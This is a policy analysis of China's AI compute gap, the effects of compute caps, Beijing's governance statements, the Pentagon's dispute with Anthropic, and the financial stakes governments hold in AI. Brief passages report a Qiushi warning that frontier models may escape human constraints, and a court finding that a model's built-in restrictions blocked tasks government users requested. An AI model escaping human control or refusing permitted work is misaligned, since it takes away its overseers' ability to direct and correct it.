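In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and combined that with Huawei's chip sales. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Of the other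 Chinese sites they examined closely, only two are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

About 11 per cent of all the 910C chips sold by August had gone to Horinger, so China could not have built many more like it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for Stargate imply roughly $20,000. Stargate will use newer chips, which makes the comparison less favourable to Huawei, but Huawei can't get those chips.

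Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This is large compared with Horinger and requires no Chinese data centres.

### Why the money has not closed the gap

China has enough electricity for computing but is short of chips, and US export controls stop it from buying most of the inputs it needs to make better ones. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) treats China's huge expansion of power generation as its main strength against the United States.

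High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest constraint on China's production of AI chips. It is stacked beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's 2025 chips relied heavily on processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled, and projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even with ten times as much smuggled memory as China's whole domestic supply, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent in 2028.

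The second constraint is the processor. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, the chipmaker Huawei depends on, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and each Huawei chip is much less powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the two gaps and finds that Huawei's chips will have roughly 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

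Chinese chips are also held back by their software tools, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls bug-prone and poorly documented. As a result, developers get less performance from an Ascend chip than its specifications suggest.

The Big Fund is meant to fix China's chip factories, and perhaps it will in the 2030s. For now, Washington has more influence over China's computing supply than the Big Fund does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States allowed China to buy three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The report also argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That conflicts with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a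 hundredfold increase would take Huawei far past Nvidia's current output. China's supply is now tightening. Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington and the US laboratories acted at the same time against smuggled chips, chips rented just outside China, and Chinese companies' use of American models' outputs to train their own.

### What a compute cap would cost China

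Suppose governments capped training runs at 10^26 operations, about the size of a recent frontier run. Horinger would need about six weeks to reach that cap if it did nothing else and ran at a third of its rated speed. Colossus 2 would need three days. Both countries could train any model the rules allowed, but the United States could no longer use its extra chips for larger runs, so the cap looks like a good deal for China.

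At 10^27 operations, the same calculation gives 14 months for Horinger and one month for Colossus 2. Chinese companies would be allowed to train at the limit but would rarely have the computing power to do so. The cap would therefore do little to hold back American companies and would not help China.

If the cap instead applied to chips, at about the size of Colossus 2, it would limit each owner's largest site to 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of that, so the cap would not constrain Huawei for years.

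Beijing could still have good reasons to refuse a cap on computing power. American laboratories may be ahead in methods and data as well as chips, and a cap would stop a follower from making up for worse methods by using more computing power than the leader. Huawei's chips also do less useful work than their ratings suggest, so an equal cap on rated performance would leave China with less usable computing power. A treaty that lasted into the 2040s would start to constrain China at about the time its factories were catching up.

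Whether that outweighs the benefit depends on what would happen without a cap. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and a cap near today's American level would stop the United States from pulling further ahead in the meantime. Chinese planners who expect to overtake the United States in the 2030s should dislike such a cap, while those who expect the gap to persist should want one, provided it came with some relief from export controls. Without that relief, China might never reach the cap.

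A cap below China's own level would hurt both countries, but the United States more. At 50,000 H100 equivalents per site, Horinger would have to switch off nearly 40 per cent of its capacity and Colossus 2 about 96 per cent, so Washington would probably be the first to object.

Enforcing any chip cap would be hard without inspectors inside the buildings. The upper end of Cottier and Bye's confidence interval for Horinger is nearly four times the lower end, even though Huawei had not hidden anything. Either government could exceed a cap by a wide margin before satellite images alone proved it.

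### Which limits Beijing has backed

Since 2023, China's internet regulator has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. The assessment mostly covers content and doesn't restrict how capable a model may be. As of November, China still had no single national AI law, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

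The NDRC promised to speed one up at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation department, also promised safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, and said companies would be pushed to disclose risks and report incidents. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026) reports the rest of the statement, which mostly favours industry: transition periods before rules take effect, help with compliance costs, and "sandboxes" where companies can test products with more room for error. Wang also called for common international safety standards and shared warnings about vulnerabilities, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). China has already led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them general and 49 for particular sectors, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). None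 of these measures limits the size of the models anyone may train.

Two weeks later Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, gave a much stronger warning in an essay on AI governance. It argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The journal repeated the warning on 27 November in a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so it was probably not a slip. Some readers still take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

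The full essay, 求是网's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), proposes remedies that are milder than its diagnosis. It calls for red lines that nobody may cross, AI that always stays under human control, and room for industry to experiment. It suggests that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and doesn't call for anyone to slow down. President Xi Jinping had similarly said in July that AI should be a horse that runs both fast and steadily, and China's account of his November talks with Trump again stressed human control.

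Beijing has been clearer about what it opposes. The Qiushi essay blames repeated rounds of unilateral export controls for splitting the industry's supply chain and destroying the trust needed for joint risk assessment and rules on military AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Yet the government's own safety framework warns that AI development may accelerate itself, so officials seem to take the risk more seriously than they take the people who raise it.

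China's opposition to US export controls fits poorly with the claim that governments protect their investments. The Big Fund owns stakes in Chinese chip companies, which gain customers whenever the United States stops Nvidia from selling to China. A government concerned mainly with its shareholdings would object less. China's need for computing power and its rivalry with the United States explain its position better.

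### Can a state that directs investment halt it more easily?

Beijing can stop a company without persuading its shareholders or winning in court. The most relevant precedent is Bitcoin mining, which also relies on buildings full of specialised chips and cheap power. In 2021 China hosted a large share of the world's mining, and the government closed most of it down within a few months. Officials can also restrain AI less visibly, because they control the policy banks, the telecom companies and many of the permits. Even a small shareholding can give the state real influence. In 2021 a state-backed entity, whose backers included the China Internet Investment Fund, took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, along with a board seat.

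The central government could also bear the financial cost of halting. If the national AI fund lost everything, the loss would equal about 0.3 per cent of a year's government revenue. Much of China's AI policy aims to get factories to use existing models, which a cap on training new ones would not affect.

The Bitcoin mining ban is a limited precedent for restricting AI. The state had invested little in mining and didn't think it needed the industry, whereas it treats AI as a source of growth and national strength. Despite the ban, covert miners had apparently brought China back to around a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining by early 2022. Chips rented abroad would be even harder to monitor.

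Local governments are a further obstacle to limiting frontier AI. They have cleared land, discounted power and promised growth from these projects. At Horinger, builders demolished villages to make room. If Beijing ordered a halt, state banks would hold the project capital and many of the loans, and provincial officials would have to account for empty buildings. The Chinese government would therefore bear more of the loss from its own order than the US government would if it stopped a privately owned laboratory.

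Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers, may soon be a case to watch. jacquesthibs reports that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the development that the Qiushi essay warns about. Beijing would not need to pass a law to tell Zhipu to wait, and the state would lose very little by doing so.

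## Governments as customers for frontier AI

China's government pays for AI mainly by building infrastructure. The US government's most direct tie to frontier AI is as a customer. In March 2026 its armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude models in a war, a week after the president had ordered every agency to stop using them. A customer has much less money at risk than an owner, and if a contract goes badly, the government can cancel it and buy elsewhere. But an office that has rebuilt its work around a model can't stop using it as quickly, and it soon wants the model's successor too.

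### What the US government buys

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department's AI office capped each agreement at $200 million (CDAO, 2025), and the department doesn't have to spend any of that. The four caps total $800 million, about 3 per cent of what the government's Intel shares were worth in early December 2026.

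The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, made government-wide deals with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches for a nominal $1, and OpenAI agreed to a similar price for ChatGPT. The government risks almost no money at that price, but its staff still get used to the products.

Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research, so the government's role is closer to that of a builder than a customer. The department announced more than $320 million for it that December.

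The much larger sums are in the defence request for fiscal 2027, the year that began in October 2026:

| Line in the request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Whole defence request | $1.5 trillion |
| Next-generation technology and autonomy | $102.5 billion |
| AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal" |
| Autonomous warfare | $54.6 billion |
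| AI infrastructure owned by the military | $4.2 billion |

The total comes from DefenseScoop, the second line from the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*, and the command-and-control figure from MeriTalk. The lines overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

These are requests, and much of the money depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill outside the yearly appropriations. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that the infrastructure line had no funding in earlier years and relies entirely on that bill. The autonomous warfare programme received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), and only $1 billion of the new request is in the base budget. Much of this programme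 is for drones. The software that flies a drone is usually far smaller than a frontier model, so a cap on frontier training would probably not affect most of that spending.

### The 30-day rule

The strongest evidence that the department expects models to keep improving is a rule that costs almost nothing. In the department's AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. This is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

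Actual use is more uneven than the strategy suggests. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes one official who refuses to look at work that staff haven't run through AI at least once. Another complained that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for everyday use, didn't let them build agents or connect it to their inbox. That official could do in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. Reliance was deeper in classified work, where Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the software the data company Palantir runs for sorting intelligence.

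### The dispute with Anthropic

According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings until early 2026. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

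The argument became more heated after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, a question Anthropic calls routine. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, took it as a warning that a model might refuse an instruction during the next operation. He told Hegseth, and recalls a "whoa moment" when the leadership saw how much it depended on one supplier.

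According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to accept the department's terms. He threatened that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge thought the two threats were incompatible, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

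Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for departments that needed time, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Two courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about the supply-chain label. The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in September by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks government users had requested. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's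 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Who needed whom

At first the department needed Anthropic. Even while threatening to cut the company off, an official said there would have to be an "orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). After the ban, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping it identify possible targets. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the switch there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael was still emailing Anthropic about contract wording and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

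Scientific American explains that changing models is slow because engineers have to remove each integration separately, the replacement has to pass new security reviews, and operators have learned one model's particular mistakes. Developers also stood to lose the agents they had built on Claude to search large amounts of data. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that a chief information officer at one federal agency planned to drag out the phase-out in the hope of a settlement.

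Yet the department did leave. Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had switched months earlier. The Korean report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (iNews24, 2026), citing the BBC, describes the department as ending its use of Claude by 5 October, more than a month after the original deadline. Michael says Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT and find xAI's Grok much faster. He has an interest in saying so, but nobody seems to have reported a serious failure caused by the change.

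Anthropic could easily have absorbed the loss of a $200 million contract, but it feared the order to contractors. The company told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. So the government's power over Anthropic came mostly from its influence over other companies, and only in small part from its own purchases.

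The department could replace Anthropic in about seven months, but only because three other American companies had models good enough to take over.

Michael's account of the mistake supports this. He regretted relying on a single model because that model might not have "kept up with the frontier". Buying from several companies solves that problem and makes it easier for Washington to restrict any one of them. But it doesn't protect against a development limit, which would hold back every supplier at once.

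The dispute could also affect limits on AI because some developers ask for regulation, and fewer will do so if a large customer punishes suppliers for it. The California judge found that Anthropic's public stance on AI safety had been a substantial motive for the sanctions. The appeals court found that the department had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for more regulation. Until that conflict is settled, other suppliers may well keep quiet.

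### Buying today's model or the next one

A limit on AI development does not stop a government's existing models from working. The California court accepted Anthropic's evidence that a deployed Claude model stays the same, and that the company can't alter it or shut it down from outside. Anthropic also can't update it like ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one.

The contract usually reveals whether the buyer is counting on new models:

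- A refresh clause, such as the 30-day rule, commits the supplier to deliver models that don't exist yet. A buyer who includes one is planning on improvement.
- Access to unreleased models is a stronger sign, because the buyer wants to be ahead of the public as well as up to date.
- The length of a contract is weaker evidence. The EU's five-year gigafactory contracts are for computing time, which buyers can spend on old models. A two-year agreement for "the latest" model, by contrast, probably assumes several new generations.

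The 30-day period under Hegseth's rule begins at public release, so if the government delayed a release, the period would begin later too. A department that wanted the model before then would need a separate agreement for early access.

Such access already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations for defensive work. The company was in court against the government at the time, and less than two months earlier Trump had written of its technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Even so, according to news reports cited by the California court, the White House budget office began preparing ways for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA started deploying it.

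### Britain's position

Britain is buying on a smaller scale and mostly from American companies. In May 2025 its Ministry of Defence announced that it would put more than £1 billion into a "digital targeting web", an AI-enabled network linking sensors and weapons, due in 2027. In September 2025 the ministry signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a secure cloud service. The targeting web needs to work on time, and the cloud contract is largely a purchase of infrastructure, so neither depends on models improving every few months.

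Like the UAE, Britain therefore has more to fear from American export controls than from a cap on training, unless it negotiates an exemption from the controls as an ally.

### Which limits a customer would resist

Limits on public release may suit a government that relies on frontier AI, because the government keeps its own access, as the agencies did with Mythos, while criminals and foreign armies have to wait. The administration's June 2026 controls on leading models are consistent with this, though they also have simpler explanations.

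The Pentagon fought a supplier's two narrow restrictions on military use for months, and Hegseth's strategy orders officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all AI contracts. I expect the department would demand a military exemption from almost any AI treaty.

A development limit would also bind the army, unless the army got such an exemption. Senior US defence officials don't seem to have taken a public position on a compute cap or a training pause. The closest they have come is in the strategy, where Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That sentence is about how quickly the forces adopt AI and doesn't mention training, but someone who holds that view would probably object to a pause meant to give researchers time to improve alignment.

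Hegseth and Michael both worry mainly about being behind adversaries or behind the best model on the market, which may give supporters of limits some hope. A pause by American companies alone would make the worry about adversaries worse. A cap that also held China back might not, and an army that was quick to adopt existing models would keep its advantage under such a cap. But Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future", and officials who plan on that basis are unlikely to trust a rival to stop.

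## How much public money is committed, and how large it is for each state

Public commitments to AI range from a $1 contract for Claude to a Chinese chip fund with 344 billion yuan. Adding such figures without rules produces a total that means little, because headlines mix money a treasury has paid with money it hopes others will pay. Totals also need to be compared with each state's revenue, since $10 billion is less than one day's revenue for the US federal government but nearly a fifth of a year's revenue for Qatar.

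### Rules for counting

Governments usually announce more than they commit and commit more than they spend. An announced sum is an intention, a committed sum has been set aside by a budget, law or signed contract, and a spent sum has left the treasury. The EU's €200 billion announcement came with €1 billion of committed money for gigafactories, and China's 60 billion yuan AI fund had traceably spent about 5.4 billion yuan after 21 months. Committed money is usually the best measure of a government's stake, because a government can quietly drop an announcement but has to break a promise to withdraw committed money.

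Guarantees should be listed separately from spending, because they can expose a state to large losses before it has spent anything. Suppose a state guarantees $30 billion of data-centre debt and estimates a 5 per cent chance that the borrower defaults and repays nothing. The expected cost is $1.5 billion and the maximum is $30 billion. If a limit on AI raised the chance of default to 50 per cent, the expected cost would rise by $13.5 billion, to $15 billion.

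Tax relief costs a government less if AI slows down. Companies would import fewer servers, for example, so the US would forgo less revenue through its tariff exemption for computer equipment. The exemption is a subsidy, but it does not add to what the government stands to lose from a slowdown.

The easiest way to avoid double counting is to assign each sum to whoever pays it, regardless of where the project is built. Both France and the UAE can claim the planned one-gigawatt campus in France, for example, because it has Emirati funding and Mistral as its user. Counting a whole funding round as state money also inflates the total. Funds Society lists a $13 billion Anthropic round as led by Qatar's and Singapore's funds, but that figure includes money from private investors. Epoch AI's database has separate rows for the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus and a 1-gigawatt phase of Stargate UAE, which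 is part of that campus, so adding the rows counts the phase twice.

Some announcements also include money that governments had already set aside. Canada's 2025 budget offered C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of it came from funds set aside in the previous year's budget. The Intel deal and China's AI fund reused money in the same way.

Finally, private investment does not count as public money, even when a president announces it. This excludes Stargate's $500 billion, most of the €109 billion that Emmanuel Macron announced for France in February 2025, and the £31 billion that American technology companies pledged to Britain in September 2025.

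### What the existing tallies leave out

No tally covers all the public money committed to AI infrastructure. Sovereign fund trackers come closest for shareholdings. Global SWF's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) counts $278 billion of deals by state-owned investors in 2025, 43 per cent of it from seven Gulf funds. AI received only $21 billion from state-owned investors over six years. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* uses the same firm's data but reports $66 billion in 2025 alone, because it counts "artificial intelligence and digitalisation" together.

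The choice of category matters just as much for a single fund. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala invested $12.9 billion in the wide category in 2025 but $4.9 billion in AI, according to EnterpriseAM. Finance News Network's *Sovereign Wealth Funds Reach Record High* lists $6 billion for Kuwait's fund and $4 billion for Qatar's in the wide category, and the AI part of either could be much smaller.

MGX, the Gulf's most active investor in AI laboratories, isn't one of Global SWF's seven funds, so the Gulf total may miss some of its deals. The sovereign funds' association, IFSWF (2026), keeps a second database and finds that the funds are concentrating their money in a smaller number of trusted markets. Trackers built around funds are likely to miss shares that a ministry holds directly, such as the Commerce Department's stake in Intel, and they don't count guarantees or purchase commitments.

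*The geography of AI compute*, published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes a method based on "cloud regions", the physical hubs from which big providers rent out computing power. A 2023 pilot found 187 regions in 39 economies, and only 13 OECD countries had hubs able to support AI training. The method records which types of chip are available in a place but not how many there are. It also leaves out government-funded facilities and private clusters, so neither a state-owned supercomputer nor Stargate would be counted.

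In Epoch AI's data, the private share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year and private ones 2.7-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 paper behind the data, reports that the computation used for the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so public machines have fallen further behind the frontier each year.

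According to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025, anonymises Chinese systems, and is no longer maintained. A newer Epoch AI dataset on chip owners shows that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, leaving at most 29 per cent for everyone else, including every government, every Chinese company and SpaceX.

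Ownership data also miss any stake that doesn't involve owning machines. A European gigafactory would count as private even though the EU had promised to buy its computing time.

### The commitments

The table applies the counting rules to eleven states and the EU. Dollar equivalents are approximate. Several sums date from 2024 or 2025, and later budgets may have added to them.

| State | Instrument | Amount committed | Date | Who holds it |
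|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intel shares, paid for with grants | $8.9 billion | August 2025 | Commerce Department |
| UAE | Data centres; laboratory shares | About $30 billion for the first gigawatt, including partners' money; share purchases mostly undisclosed | May 2025 | G42 and partners; MGX |
| Saudi Arabia | Shares in xAI, now SpaceX | $3 billion | February 2026 | Humain |
| Qatar | Data-centre partnership; Anthropic shares | $20 billion, including Brookfield's money; share purchases undisclosed | December 2025 | Qatar Investment Authority |
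| EU | Promise to buy computing time | €1 billion ($1.2 billion) | July 2026 | EuroHPC JU |
| China | Chip fund, including the AI fund | 344 billion yuan ($50 billion) | May 2024 | Finance ministry, state banks |
| Japan | Research contracts, subsidies and shares for Rapidus | ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) to fiscal 2027 | November 2025 | Industry ministry and its IT agency |
| South Korea | Loans and investments | 30 trillion won ($21 billion) for AI over five years, about half state-backed | December 2025 | Korea Development Bank |
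| India | Subsidised computing time, grants | 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years | March 2024 | IndiaAI Mission |
| UK | Computing, investment in AI companies | £2 billion ($2.7 billion) | June 2025 | Science and technology department |
| France | Investments by a state bank | Up to €10 billion ($11.5 billion) by 2029 | February 2025 | Bpifrance |
| Canada | Supercomputers, data-centre support, help with computing costs | C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) over five years | April 2024 | Industry department |

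Japan has made the largest single commitment outside China and the Gulf, to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. Japan had largely lost that business to Taiwan and South Korea. Most of the ¥2.9 trillion for Rapidus pays for research and equipment. Only about ¥250 billion was to buy shares, along with a golden share that lets the government veto some decisions. Japan's wider plan is to support chips and AI with at least ¥10 trillion in grants, loans and guarantees by fiscal 2030. A collapse in demand for AI chips would hurt Rapidus, but its factory could also make chips for cars and phones, so Japan's stake in frontier AI is smaller than its stake in Rapidus.

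South Korea's 150 trillion won National Growth Fund covers chips, batteries, biotechnology and other industries as well as AI. Half of the money is supposed to come from banks, pension funds and other investors, and the state's half comes from bonds that the government guarantees. Separately, in 2025 the government budgeted 1.46 trillion won, about $1 billion, to buy some 13,000 advanced chips, which domestic cloud companies house. Later that year Nvidia promised to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, but only about 50,000 were for the government.

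India mostly supports AI computing through the IndiaAI Mission, which pays part of the hourly price of using chips for start-ups, universities and public bodies. Private cloud companies own the chips. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put India's subsidy for chips at $600 million in 2024, about half of the mission's budget. If AI chips lost their value, the cloud companies would bear the loss, and the subsidy might buy more hours of computing.

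The institute uses "public compute" for schemes in which governments fund computing access for particular groups through hardware, vouchers or public supercomputers. Britain and Canada have typical schemes. Britain's £2 billion includes up to £500 million for a unit that can invest in British AI companies, and the government separately promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, much of whose work will be ordinary science. Canada's C$2 billion consists of up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, C$700 million to encourage private data centres and C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. Neither country could lose much if AI share prices fell.

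France has bought and run supercomputers for years through a state agency called GENCI. Bpifrance's €10 billion, by contrast, goes into AI companies, so the state would share their losses. That figure is a maximum, and it is unclear how much of it Bpifrance has invested.

### Beside private spending

The commitments in the table total roughly $160 billion, counting only half of South Korea's figure. This total is too high in places because it includes Brookfield's money in Qatar and all the partners' money in Abu Dhabi. It is too low in others because it leaves out the Gulf's undisclosed share purchases, the Chinese state telecom companies, tax breaks, and the US defence requests that Congress hasn't funded. China's policy banks could be the largest omission. If a tenth of their 1.3 trillion yuan of project capital went to AI, that would add about $18 billion.

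Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more on capital projects in three months than the governments in the table have committed over several years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the whole of 2026 was $720 to $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the figure for five companies at up to $828 billion. Some of that money pays for warehouses and offices, but most of the recent growth is for AI.

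If the public commitments are spread over five years, they come to about $32 billion a year, or 4 to 5 per cent of the four companies' 2026 spending. Governments aren't paying for most of the AI boom, but that amount could still be a lot for the ones that pay it.

### Working out the stake ratio

For shares and buildings, the stake ratio works out as:

stake ratio = (value of holdings × share of value lost) ÷ one year's revenue

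The United States' 433.3 million Intel shares are worth $25.3 billion at the early December price of about $58.50. If a limit on frontier AI halved their value, the loss would be $12.7 billion. Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) puts federal receipts at $5.40 trillion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The loss would therefore equal 0.23 per cent of annual receipts, or about 21 hours of federal revenue. At June's record share price, it would have been 0.57 per cent.

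The assumed loss of half is a stress test, and the shares have already fallen by more than half since June. In the same fiscal year, the treasury refunded $145 billion of tariffs after a Supreme Court ruling, more than eleven times the hypothetical loss. Adding the 5 per cent of OpenAI that Altman has discussed, at its March valuation, would raise the ratio to only about 0.6 per cent.

The UAE's ratio depends on several assumptions:

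- MGX's Anthropic shares were worth at least $18 billion on 20 November, given the paper gain it reported the day before. Its OpenAI and SpaceX shares have no public value, and $12 billion is a guess, which makes $30 billion in all.
- The state owns all of these shares. This overstates the stake, since MGX also invests for outsiders.
- The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are finished, cost $44 billion a gigawatt as in Epoch AI's estimate, and belong entirely to Emirati state interests. That adds $8.8 billion and again probably overstates the stake.
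- The federal and emirate governments together collect about $150 billion a year, roughly their 2024 level.
- A limit halves the value of everything.

The loss would be $19.4 billion, a ratio of 13 per cent, which is more than 50 times the American ratio. If outsiders own half of the laboratory shares, the ratio falls to 8 per cent. Abu Dhabi's own ratio would be higher than the country's, because the emirate holds most of the stake but collects only part of the revenue.

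The next table applies the same halving to other states and to projects that nobody has finished yet.

| Holdings | Value | Loss if halved | Yearly revenue | Stake ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Intel shares | $25.3 billion | $12.7 billion | $5.4 trillion | 0.23% |
| China: Big Fund, third phase | $50 billion | $25 billion | $3.1 trillion | 0.8% |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain's $3 billion purchase | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $336 billion | 0.4% |
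| Saudi Arabia: the same, plus 1.9 gigawatts | $87 billion | $43 billion | $336 billion | 13% |
| Qatar: half of the Brookfield partnership | $10 billion | $5 billion | $54 billion | 9% |
| UAE: laboratory shares, 200 megawatts | $38.8 billion | $19.4 billion | $150 billion | 13% |
| UAE: laboratory shares, 5 gigawatts | $250 billion | $125 billion | $150 billion | 83% |

The UAE is the only state in the table that already looks heavily exposed. Saudi Arabia and Qatar would be too if they built what they have announced and paid for it themselves, but that is far from certain. Private investors would probably own much of a finished 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, so 83 per cent is close to an upper bound.

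About three-quarters of the UAE's potential loss from AI limits now comes from its shares in laboratories, which could lose much of their value under a development limit. If its data centres reached 5 gigawatts, they would account for nearly nine-tenths of the loss, so export controls would matter more than a development limit.

The Saudi government depends heavily on oil, which provided 757 billion of its 1,259 billion riyals of revenue in 2024, or 60 per cent. If the oil price halved and oil revenue fell in proportion, the government would lose 30 per cent of its revenue every year until the price recovered, whereas a fall in the value of shares or buildings is a one-time loss. Humain's stake in SpaceX is trivial by comparison, and even the UAE's 13 per cent is less than half of the 30 per cent that the Saudi government would lose in a single year.

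A rich state can also cover a loss from its savings. Ibrahim (2026) reports that state-owned investors in the UAE, including its central bank, manage 10.75 trillion dirhams (about $2.9 trillion). The loss of $19.4 billion is 0.7 per cent of that. Abu Dhabi probably doesn't need MGX's shares to fund public services, so a fall in the shares' value would not force spending cuts. The revenue ratio therefore overstates the pressure on the UAE's budget, but it does show that the UAE has bet far more on AI, for its size, than any large country.

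### What the ratio omits

The stake ratio counts only what a state owns or has promised to pay, which for the United States is the smaller part of its financial interest in AI. The chip companies Intel, Arm and Marvell lost about $890 billion of market value between their June records and early November, according to Phillips. If only a tenth of that would otherwise have become gains taxed at the 20 per cent federal rate, the treasury would eventually lose about $18 billion on these three companies alone, more than it would lose if its Intel shares halved in value. Tax revenue from AI companies' profits would fall too.

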